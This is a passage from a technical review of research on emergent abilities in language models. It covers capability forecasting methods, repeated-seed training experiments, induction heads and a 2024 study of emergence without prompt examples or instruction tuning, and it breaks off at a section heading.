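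Someone who knew the loss threshold could use a scaling law to work out the compute a model needs to reach it, but the researchers knew it only because some of their models had already crossed it. Their 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens each, stayed close to chance on all four tests. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from the performance of models with higher loss. The threshold of 2.2 is also specific to their text and tokenizer, so another developer could not apply it directly.

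Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from models below the threshold. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. A model that scores at chance when prompted may do better after fine-tuning, and the more examples it gets, the weaker the model that can benefit. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted the formula

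*E* = *k*(log *D*)^α + *c*,

where *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *k*, α and *c* are fitted constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, and checked the result against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 units of loss of the true one. The method could forecast across about a fourfold increase in training compute on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but only about a twofold increase on the other two tests. By comparison, PaLM's score on Word in Context rose with its last increase in scale, which multiplied compute by about eight. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of its compute, but the smaller models already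 showed those abilities.

The researchers also tried a forecast whose outcome they didn't know. The LLaMA 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, solved less than 0.2% of a difficult set of programming problems. The method predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but there was no larger LLaMA 2 model to test. The four benchmarks they could check were all ones that larger models were known to pass, so the results don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

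### Forecasting methods from 2025 and 2026

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier instead of making the model better. They give a small model part of a worked solution, or combine its predictions for each token with those of a stronger "teacher" model, and measure how its score rises with the amount of help. In its simplest form their formula is

accuracy = σ(*aC* + *bH* + *c*),

where *C* is the logarithm of training compute, *H* is the amount of help, *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Extra help therefore acts like extra compute. Once they have fitted the formula to small models with help, they set *H* to zero and *C* to the size of the larger model.

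Their best result was on Delphi, an openly available family of models built to study scaling. They used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, and came within 3 percentage points. The true score was 25.9%, while the small models scored no more than about 2% without help. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was off by 13 points.

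This is a thousandfold extrapolation on one of the benchmarks where the Zhipu and Tsinghua models had scored no better than chance. It is strong evidence against the idea that near-zero scores make an ability unpredictable in principle. But it covers only one benchmark and one model family, and the forecasts depended on training several copies of the small models with different random seeds. When most sizes had only one copy, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

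With simpler hints that need no teacher, the method beat an ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. Across all families and benchmarks in the main results, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. Those results exclude families in which every model scored zero, on the grounds that the prediction would be trivial. But a safety team may want that prediction, to know whether the next model will still be unable to do something.

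*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network. The team includes all three researchers who reported the 39% figure, and they argue that the restricted formulas were at fault, not the problem itself. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a training run, together with the probabilities the model assigned to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. The team trained it on the records of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters and tested it on models with up to 12 billion. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. The ranges it predicted would contain the true score 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time.

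Small errors are less impressive when scores hardly vary. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training records would have been off by only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. Hu and colleagues tested only tasks with fixed answer choices. Their method needs a run that has already started, so it could warn a developer partway through training a large model but not beforehand.

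As tested so far, the proxy metrics of Patel and colleagues have the same limitation. The researchers pass an expert's written solution through a model and record, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely ones. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still follow a good solution to it. Across six hard reasoning benchmarks, rankings of 18 models based on a combination of such measures had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual performance, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on general text. The researchers also used the first 80,000 steps of a single 7-billion-parameter model's training to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps. The average error over ten tests was 2.4 points, about half that of forecasts from loss or compute, although those forecasts were closer on five of the ten. Patel and colleagues have not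 shown that their forecasts carry over from small models to large ones, or work for hard reasoning or for agents, which perform tasks over many steps.

A model's score also depends on how much useful material its prompt contains. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025), Montgomery, Park and colleagues included this in a formula for predicting scores. They fitted it to versions of two Llama 2 models and tested it on five other models with up to about 13 times as much compute. Thirteen of the fifteen predictions were within 7 points of the actual score, but one was 26 points too low.

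For risk, the best model that someone could build with a given amount of compute matters more than a typical one. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to predicting the best performance than the average. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the estimated score was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. They checked this only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, so the check tests whether the estimates hold over time but not whether they extend to larger models.

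The estimates for difficult mathematics became outdated. For models with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable score rose from an estimated 3% when the data began in 2022 to 94% when it ended in 2026. Since model size was fixed, the gain must have come from other changes, such as better data and training methods. A forecast based only on the size of the next model would have missed nearly all of the gain.

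### Forecasts of hazardous abilities

All of these studies used ordinary tests of mathematics, science, language and general knowledge. Snell and colleagues gave deception, biological risks and malicious software as reasons for wanting forecasts, but did not try to forecast any of them. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not explore hints for safety tests, though they think doing so would be especially worthwhile. Their method needs a checked solution to every problem, so testing a hazardous task would require someone to write out how to do it. Tests of agents are also expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a leading model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000.

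Some forecasting work concerns harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes attempts to forecast whether a model will memorise a particular passage of its training text, using smaller models or the early part of the same run. It also cites 2025 work by Jones and colleagues on help with dangerous chemical synthesis and on power-seeking actions. That work comes closest to the feared abilities, but *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities, describes it as forecasting failures at deployment scale, that is, what a model will do once a great many people are using it. This differs from forecasting what a larger model will be able to do. The same survey ranked forecasting new abilities as the most promising area of research it covered.

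*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating how much a new model would help people do something harmful from its benchmark scores alone. Trials that measure this help directly can take months, while new models come out every few weeks. Researchers could use past trials to learn how the help relates to benchmark scores. Nobody has yet built such a tool, and it would probably need different benchmarks for biology and for hacking. It would also work only if easier abilities reliably predicted dangerous ones, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says it is unclear whether they always do.

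## Experiments that train small models many times

Most scaling curves have only one model at each size, because training a large model again costs as much as training it the first time. But two runs that differ only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, produce different models. A curve with one model per size therefore can't separate the effect of size from random variation between runs. To see how much results vary, several groups have trained small models many times, sometimes hundreds of times.

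### How luck can look like a threshold

Here is an invented example. Suppose that a training run on some task either succeeds, and the model scores 85%, or fails, and it scores 5%. A small model succeeds in 40% of runs and a slightly larger one in 60%. The average score then rises from 37% (0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 5) to 53%, but the most common score leaps from 5% to 85%. A researcher who trains each size once will see one of these curves:

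| Small model | Larger model | Chance | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 36% | A jump from 5% to 85% |
| Fails | Fails | 24% | No ability at either size |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 24% | Full ability at both sizes |
| Succeeds | Fails | 16% | A collapse from 85% to 5% |

None of these looks like the real change, a 16-point rise in the average. The most likely of them is a jump. Scoring did not create the jump, because the model that succeeded can do the task and the one that failed cannot. The chance of success, however, changed gradually.

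The same reasoning applies to warnings. If a still smaller model succeeds in 5% of training runs, a single run will fail 19 times out of 20, but 60 runs have about a 95% chance of including at least one success.

### Two hundred runs on addition

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, from a Harvard team led by Rosie Zhao and Tian Qin, argues that sudden jumps in scores arise in this way. The team trained small transformers (the type of network behind most current language models) to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. A model can pass only if it has learned a procedure that works on numbers longer than those it has seen. The team made this feasible by having the models write each answer from the last digit to the first and by labeling each digit's position in the problems. They used 200 seeds at every size and varied either the number of layers or the width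 of each layer.

At many sizes, the scores fell into a high cluster and a low one. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs scoring above 20% also rose gradually, except from two layers to three.

That exception shows that size can impose a real threshold. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or, in the other series, once they were wide enough, but well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone who trained only one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high, and might have called the ability impossible at sizes where it was only unlikely.

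The Harvard team also checked whether exact scoring had created the two clusters. They rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes smoothly as a model's probabilities change, and the clusters remained. This answers the "mirage" argument more directly than another example of a jump would, since all the models compared were the same size.

The team also trained models to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, and tested them on sequences of 60. As the layers got wider, average accuracy fell and then recovered. Accuracy among the successful runs rose steadily, so the dip came entirely from a temporary fall in the chance that a run succeeded. The same effect might explain the dips that Jason Wei described on some tasks, but confirming this would require repeated training runs of much larger models.

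Small details of a task can determine whether the random seed affects what a model learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports two runs on three-digit addition that used the same training method but different seeds. Accuracy on new problems jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens with one seed and never rose above chance with the other. On nine-digit addition, accuracy rose smoothly to nearly 100%. The paper's explanation is that the shorter sums were single tokens, which gave the model no consistent pressure to learn the structure of numbers.

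### Repeated retraining of Qwen2.5

Training a useful language model from scratch hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so the Harvard team retrained existing ones. They took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random weights each time.

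When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored close to zero. At 10%, the scores split into one cluster near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around chance or better. A larger version of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently reached that level at 10%, so increasing the model's size had a similar effect to increasing the share of MMLU questions.

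The two clusters remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test on the 10% mixture found a split that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. Measuring loss also revealed clusters among the weakest models that accuracy had hidden. But the models' loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer who looked only at that figure could not have told which models had recovered the ability.

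The models were learning something fairly modest, though. A score near zero is much worse than guessing and means that a model wasn't giving valid multiple-choice answers, so the split was mainly between models that had relearned the answer format and models that had not. All of them also started from a network that had already learned MMLU before the team damaged it. The experiment therefore tests how reliably models regain an ability, which may differ from how they first learn it.

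Other work suggests that format is an important part of MMLU's jump in ordinary training too. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 26% when they had to choose a letter from A to D. When scored by comparing the probabilities of the answers' wording, they averaged 37%, and that average had been rising steadily. The models had evidently picked up some of the relevant knowledge before they could use it in the standard format.

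Madaan and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and at around 800 billion tokens both its score on the standard format and the probability it gave to correct answers jumped. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the "mirage" paper, were on this team, so they have themselves reported a jump that appears on a continuous measure. However, the result comes from only one run.

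The Harvard team's grammar experiment may be the most relevant to safety. The team trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. A model should turn "the dog that can't bark can swim" into "can the dog that can't bark swim?" by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A cruder rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb instead, gives "can't the dog that bark can swim?" Every question in the training data was consistent with both rules. Three-layer models scored about 70% on new sentences that distinguished the rules, which means they followed neither consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero.

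Models that follow either rule get almost everything right on sentences like those in training. Two models trained the same way can therefore pass the same ordinary tests but behave in opposite ways on unfamiliar input. In this experiment, the larger models were more sharply divided. An experiment on English auxiliaries can't settle whether anything similar happens with goals or honesty.

### When an ability arrives during training

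The Harvard experiments mostly compared models at the end of training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at when during training an ability first appears. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

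One task was to finish a repeated string. The prompt contained a string that began with 1 and ended with 8 9, then the same string up to the 8, so the right next token was 9. All ten runs at 160 million parameters could do this by the end of training, as could all ten at 410 million. At smaller sizes, some runs never learned it. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied with the random seed.

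The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the jump did not come from scoring answers as pass or fail. Most copies are 1,000 training steps apart, which is less than 1% of the run but about 2 billion tokens. The rise might look less steep with more frequent copies.

Baherwani and colleagues looked at the models' attention patterns to find out what had changed. An *attention head* is a part of a transformer that lets the model use information from other tokens when it processes a given token. For each token, the head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones. The full table of these weights is the head's *attention pattern*.

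Two heads work together in the repetition task. One gives most of its weight to the previous token, so the 9 in the first string carries a record of the 8 before it. When the model reaches the final 8, the other head gives most of its weight to the 9 that followed the earlier 8, which raises the probability of another 9. Both heads spread their weights roughly evenly over the text before the jump and had clear patterns after it.

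The researchers then tested whether these patterns were what the earlier model lacked. They ran the prompt through the last copy saved before the jump, replacing one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the next copy. They repeated this for each head and selected the 16 whose replacement most raised the probability of the correct token. Replacing all 16 patterns together, with nothing else in the earlier model changed, recovered most of the difference between the two copies.

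This is good causal evidence that the rest of the mechanism was already in place. The result is modest, though, because the procedure makes the ability appear only one saved copy earlier, and it needs a later model that already has the ability. Choosing heads by their effect on the same prompt also makes a positive result more likely.

Even within one run, the jump also came at different times for different prompts. For prompts of the same kind, the most important heads in the 410-million-parameter models overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads. Accuracy over a large set of prompts may therefore rise more gradually than the probability on any one prompt.

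To study the cause more closely, Baherwani and colleagues trained tiny transformers on puzzles whose ideal attention pattern they knew. In one, each output depended on 3 of 16 input bits, which the network had to discover. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. When the researchers nudged the attention weights towards the right positions, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In another puzzle, when the inputs were long enough, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps without this nudge but started to improve after about 100 steps with it.

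These results suggest that training spends much of its time searching for a useful pattern, and that little improves until it finds one. More heads would mean more chances to find one. That would explain why larger models succeed earlier and more often, and why the seed matters.

### In-context learning and induction heads

The two heads in the repetition task form a circuit that researchers at Anthropic had already studied. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) call a head an *induction head* if it finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a text, such a head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

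The Anthropic team linked induction heads to in-context learning, which they measured as how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. One-layer models showed neither change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the job of an induction head, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too.

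In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is only correlational, and the researchers had as few as 15 saved copies of a model from a training run. Their measure of in-context learning also covers any use of earlier text, not just learning a task from worked examples. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) mentions later work that attributes the ability to learn from worked examples to a different set of heads.

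So an ability that underlies much of what people do with language models appeared abruptly during training, but at about the same point and to about the same degree in models of many sizes. By the 2022 definition it is hardly emergent, except in comparison with a one-layer model. Evidence that an ability jumps during training does not establish that it jumps between model sizes.

This jump is also predictable. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different settings and fitted the formula

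*U* = *T* / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62),

where *U* is the number of training updates before induction heads begin to form, *B* is the number of text passages in each update, *C* is the length of each passage in tokens, and *T* is a constant of about 570,000. Doubling the length of the passages, for example, cuts the number of updates by about a third. Predicted and observed points had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Three seeds gave closely matching results for each of the six settings the researchers repeated.

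Induction heads show that a sudden change can be predictable and need not depend much on luck. However, researchers did not work out the formula until three years after the Anthropic paper described the jump.

### How many jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how total loss can follow a smooth scaling law even if abilities arrive in jumps. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of a great many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most useful ones first. Each new skill reduces the loss by a tiny amount, and because the skills arrive at different times, the total falls smoothly.

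The model also accounts for the shape of the curve. Suppose that the *k*th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant, and that every skill saves the same amount of loss whenever it is used. A model that has learned the first *n* skills still pays for all the rest, so its avoidable loss is proportional to

(*n*+1)^−(α+1) + (*n*+2)^−(α+1) + … ≈ *n*^−α / α.

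Avoidable loss falls as a power law in *n*, the number of skills a model has learned. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its size, loss also follows a power law in size. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083, so doubling the number of skills would remove only about 6% of the avoidable loss.

One experiment used an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a network received 100 bits and had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Loss on each subtask fell suddenly and at a different point, while total loss followed a smooth power law.

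On real language, the loss for some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but for most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens takes several skills. They admit that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run per size. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that their model accurately predicts how the number of parameters affects loss but usually underestimates the effect of more training steps.

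Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked directly for hidden jumps. They trained a model on three-digit addition and grouped the examples whose loss fell at the same time. The groups corresponded to digit positions in the answer. When they also separated the loss changes by the direction the weights were moving, they found another group, for carrying a digit, that the ordinary loss curves did not show.

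This explains how total loss can hide a sudden change on one task, as Ganguli and colleagues pointed out. If a skill lowered the loss by 2 on one token in 100,000, total loss would fall by only 0.00002 when the model acquired it, which no one would notice. In-context learning produced a visible bump only because it helps with so many tokens.

### Larger models and signs of a coming jump

It is unclear how far these findings apply to large models. Average benchmark scores usually depend little on the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released most of the repeated Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues later used, found only two runs out of fifty with unusual accuracy for their size. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of one set-up had average scores of 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%. Madaan and colleagues'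 ten models typically differed by less than one percentage point on most benchmarks. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports larger differences, of 2 to 4%, among models with 1.3 billion parameters.

These figures are consistent with the experiments on single tasks. The Pythia runs that look stable on average are the same runs in which the repetition skill appeared at unpredictable times, and van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between seeds on individual answers. An average over many questions hides this variation, much as total loss does. The seed should also matter most near a threshold, but Madaan and colleagues' repeated models were still at chance on standard MMLU when training stopped. They had only one model that went past the jump, so they couldn't tell how much the jump's timing depended on the seed.

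If luck matters at large scale, a forecast for a new ability should be a probability, because the developer will train the model once and see only one of the possible outcomes. Repeated small runs could help estimate that probability, just as they improved van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts.

A jump in performance may also follow gradual changes inside the model. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that slowly build useful internal features while still failing a task, and then master it suddenly. A developer who knew which features to look for might get a warning of the jump before scores improve.

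The order in which abilities arrive may be easier to predict than their timing. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word or translating it and then reversing the letters, in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and models usually learned combined tasks after their parts. But the order was no longer consistent when they defined arrival relative to each model's own best score.

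Liu and colleagues could also predict the learning curve of a combined task from tasks with similar internal representations, without testing the combined task during training. But they built those representations only from prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the method can't yet warn of an ability that a model doesn't have.

None of these experiments tested planning or deception. In the quantization model, performance on a task improves gradually with model size if the task draws on skills that models learn at widely separated sizes, and sharply if it depends on one skill or on several learned at similar sizes. Planning and deception presumably draw on many skills, so they would be more likely to improve gradually, unless lacking any one skill makes the whole attempt fail.

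## The 2024 experiment that removed examples and instructions

Repeated training runs show how much an ability's appearance can depend on a model's size and on luck. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath, studied another possible cause, the help a model gets from its prompt and from instruction tuning. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, they argue that earlier studies never separated this help from what a model can do without it. The University of Bath based its announcement that AI poses no existential threat on this study.

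Researchers don't usually call an ability emergent if a model was trained on that very task. Lu and colleagues extend this principle to worked examples in prompts, which they consider a form of training because the model infers the task from them. They suspect that instruction tuning provides similar help indirectly. They therefore looked for emergent abilities in base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, using zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples.

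The 2022 definition is less strict, because an ability that depends entirely on in-context learning can still meet it. Wei and colleagues drew many of their examples from few-shot prompts.

Lu and colleagues also distinguish formal linguistic abilities, such as grammar, from functional ones, such as common sense, social understanding and reasoning. They regard formal abilities and factual recall as harmless. They are concerned about functional abilities that might appear unpredictably in larger models and prove hazardous.

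### Models, tasks and scoring

The team tested 20 models, from a 60-million-parameter version of Google's T5 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Most came in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The team tested the 13 GPT and T5 models on all 22 tasks, but the seven Falcon and LLaMA models on only four.

The team tested 14 of the 17 BIG-Bench tasks that earlier work had called emergent in GPT-3, leaving out three that required free-form answers that were hard to score automatically. For comparison, they added seven other BIG-Bench tasks chosen at random and the GSM8K word problems. In one task, Implicatures, a speaker asks "But aren't you afraid?", someone answers "Ma'am, sharks never attack anybody", and the model must decide whether the answer means yes or no.

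Each prompt contained either five worked examples or none. In early trials, base models responded to ordinary questions by inventing more answer options or questions, so the team rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence that listed the possible answers and ended with words such as "but the correct answer is".

A base model may still answer in its own words, so most of the results use BERTScore accuracy. A separate language model compares the answer with each option, and the closest option counts as the model's choice. For tasks with numbers or coded answers, the team required an exact match. They also tried edit distance, which gives partial credit, and found no additional emergent abilities, so their result does not depend on all-or-nothing scoring.

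The team checked whether its set-up could detect the jumps that earlier studies had reported, and instruction-tuned models with worked examples reproduced them. The team also ran a version in which models could answer with just a letter. One author read 50 answers from each of 19 tasks to see whether the automatic scoring had missed correct ones.

### What GPT-3 could do without help

This is how the 175-billion-parameter base model did with no examples:

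| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No better than chance (9 tasks) | Causal judgement, English proverbs, rhyming, tracking shuffled objects, GSM8K, Codenames, figures of speech, logical deduction, modified arithmetic |
| Above chance, as smaller models' scores would predict (9 tasks) | Implicatures, Commonsense QA, analytic entailment, common morphemes, fact checking, phrase relatedness, physical intuition, Social IQA, strange stories |
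| Above chance, and not predictable from smaller models (4 tasks) | Nonsense-word grammar, Hindu knowledge, misconceptions, Strategy QA |

Only the four tasks in the last row count as emergent, and Lu and colleagues argue that none of them shows reasoning. Nonsense-word grammar tests a formal ability, such as finding the verb in "The grilshaws bolheavened whincely", where the ending "-ed" identifies it. Questions about Hindu mythology need only recall. On misconceptions and Strategy QA, both two-option tasks, GPT-3 beat chance by less than five percentage points.

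Strategy QA fits this argument least well. The team sampled 50 of its questions and judged that a model could not answer 23 of them from memory. One question in the dataset is whether an escapee could swim nonstop from Alcatraz to Siberia. GPT-3 got 58% of the hand-checked sample right, compared with 49% for guessing, but with only 50 answers, luck could easily explain the difference.

The middle row matters more for the safety argument. Lu and colleagues class eight of its nine tasks as functional. For five of those eight, they judged that a model could answer at most 4 of 50 sampled questions from memory. Commonsense QA is the clearest case: the hand check found 54% of answers correct, while guessing would have scored 20%. So without examples or instruction tuning, GPT-3 was doing something that, by the team's own classification, required more than grammar and recall. They exclude these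 abilities only because smaller models already showed signs of them.

The experiment found no *unpredictable* reasoning in GPT-3, but it does not rule out reasoning that improves steadily with scale.

Even the label "predictable" is rather loose here. The team judged it from only four sizes of base model, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. The second largest, GPT-J, came from a different developer and was trained on different data. The label could also change with the answer format. Physical intuition was predictable when models wrote out their answers, but not when they could answer with a letter. Lu and colleagues discount that result because the questions, such as which type of bond holds sodium chloride together, mostly test memory.

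### Inability or a misunderstood question

The hand check also raises a question about the tasks on which the base model did badly. On Implicatures, the automatic method scored the sampled answers at 58%, but the human reader found only 6% correct, far below the 48% expected from guessing yes or no. On analytic entailment, another two-option task, the automatic method gave 48%, the same as guessing, and the human reader found 14% correct.

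A model attempting yes-or-no questions would be very unlikely to get only 6% right. More likely, it often gave neither answer, and the scoring program matched its irrelevant text to whichever option was closer. Lu and colleagues were checking whether automatic scoring hid successes, and on most tasks it didn't. They also report that base models could generally tell what a task required, citing yes-or-no answers on causal judgement. The Implicatures figure suggests that the models could not do this on every task.

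Madaan and colleagues had the same difficulty with MMLU's answer format. A base model may score low zero-shot because it can't do the task, or only because it hasn't understood what the user wants.

Worked examples help with both problems, but they contain too little information to teach most skills from scratch. If a question has two options, each correct answer supplies at most one bit of information, so five answers supply at most five bits. That may be enough to show a model which task to do and how to answer, but it is far too little to teach the model how people hint at things in English, so most of that skill must already be in the weights.

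The Bath researchers now describe the process in similar terms. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) argue that models extrapolate from patterns in their training data and that the examples determine which patterns the models use. But examples can do more than set the format. The paper cites experiments in which models still sorted film reviews correctly after researchers swapped the labels "positive" and "negative", or replaced them with "Foo" and "Bar".

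If the skill is mostly in the model's weights, removing the examples partly tests whether the model can do a task without being shown how. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't measure the most the model can do for a user who knows how to prompt it.

### Examples compared with instruction tuning

Instruction-tuned models often succeed without examples, and the second part of the 2024 study tried to explain why. Lu and colleagues compared GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters that was given worked examples, with Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 770 million parameters that was given none. They chose Flan-T5-large because examples did not improve its scores, which they took to mean that it was too small for ordinary in-context learning.

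They reasoned that if instruction tuning gave a model a fundamentally different ability, the two models would solve largely different tasks. Instead, on 16 of 21 tasks, either both models did markedly better than chance or neither did. The five exceptions were Hindu knowledge, Codenames, analytic entailment, logical deduction and Implicatures. Some have simple explanations. For instance, GPT-J is larger and remembers more facts about Hinduism, and Codenames has complicated instructions that are hard for a base model.

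The team then compared Flan-T5-large with two instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, each more than 200 times its size, without giving any of them examples. The results agreed on 16 of 22 tasks. Lu and colleagues conclude that neither size nor extra training on program code much affects which tasks an instruction-tuned model can solve, and that further scaling probably won't either.

Based on these results, the researchers propose that instruction tuning teaches a model to convert an instruction into the form that in-context learning needs. The model could then use the same mechanism it uses when given examples. They call this "implicit in-context learning" and leave its exact workings to later research.

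### What overlap can show about a mechanism

Some overlap would happen by chance. If each model solved 60% of the tasks, chosen at random, they would agree on about 52% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), or 11 out of 21. They actually agreed on 16, which calls for an explanation, but implicit in-context learning is only one of several possible explanations.

Any two reasonably capable models will tend to succeed on the easier tasks. Both models may also have gained similar abilities from predicting text, and examples and instruction tuning may be separate ways of bringing those abilities out. Two systems can succeed and fail at the same tasks without working in the same way, just as a pocket calculator and a pupil with a pencil can both do long division.

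The weak step is the claim that a fundamentally different ability would lead to little overlap. A model that could reason about social situations should do well on Social IQA, but so might one that merely copied a pattern from examples, so success on that task doesn't show which of the two a model is doing.

The choice of Flan-T5-large also causes a problem. If the model succeeds by using the mechanism behind in-context learning, it is a little odd that examples don't help it. Perhaps the instruction already provides everything the model needs. But then the lack of improvement from examples doesn't show that the model is too small to learn from them, which was the reason for choosing it.

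Counting a task as solved whenever a model beats chance also hides most of what a larger model gains. On a yes-or-no task, a model that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time both count as solving it, but only the second would be much use for a job with many steps. The agreement between Flan-T5-large and the GPT-3 models is therefore little evidence of whether larger models become more reliable.

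Researchers have to look inside the models to find out whether instructions and examples use the same mechanism. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, using about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They presented each task in two ways. For the capitals task, the prompt contained either examples ("Japan" followed by "Tokyo", and so on) or an instruction to give the capital.

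For each way of presenting a task, the researchers recorded the average output of every attention head while the model was doing the task successfully. They then gave the model an unhelpful prompt and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average, to see which replacements made the correct answer more likely. They added together the averages from the 20 most useful heads to get a single list of numbers, called a *function vector*. When they added an instruction-based vector to a model's internal activity, its accuracy with no examples or instructions rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best cases. These heads therefore carry information about which task to perform.

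The models used mostly different heads for examples and instructions. The two sets of 20 shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would usually share none, so the mechanisms do overlap. But instruction tuning didn't increase the number of shared heads. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the tuning adds another way of working out the task.

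This is better evidence than a list of solved tasks, and it suggests that implicit in-context learning isn't the whole explanation. But the models were fairly small and the tasks easy, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that another method might reveal a common representation they missed.

Models can reach similar scores through different mechanisms in other cases too. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared models that saw five MMLU examples with models fine-tuned to reach a similar score. The models given examples grouped questions by subject, such as law or physics, in their early layers, while the fine-tuned models grouped them more clearly by answer letter in their later layers. *IA2*, a 2025 study of other Llama and Qwen models, likewise found that fine-tuning on a set of examples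 produced different internal activity from putting them in the prompt. These findings weaken the analogy between prompts and training, although Lu and colleagues say their argument does not depend on how in-context learning works.

### The follow-up with 90 models

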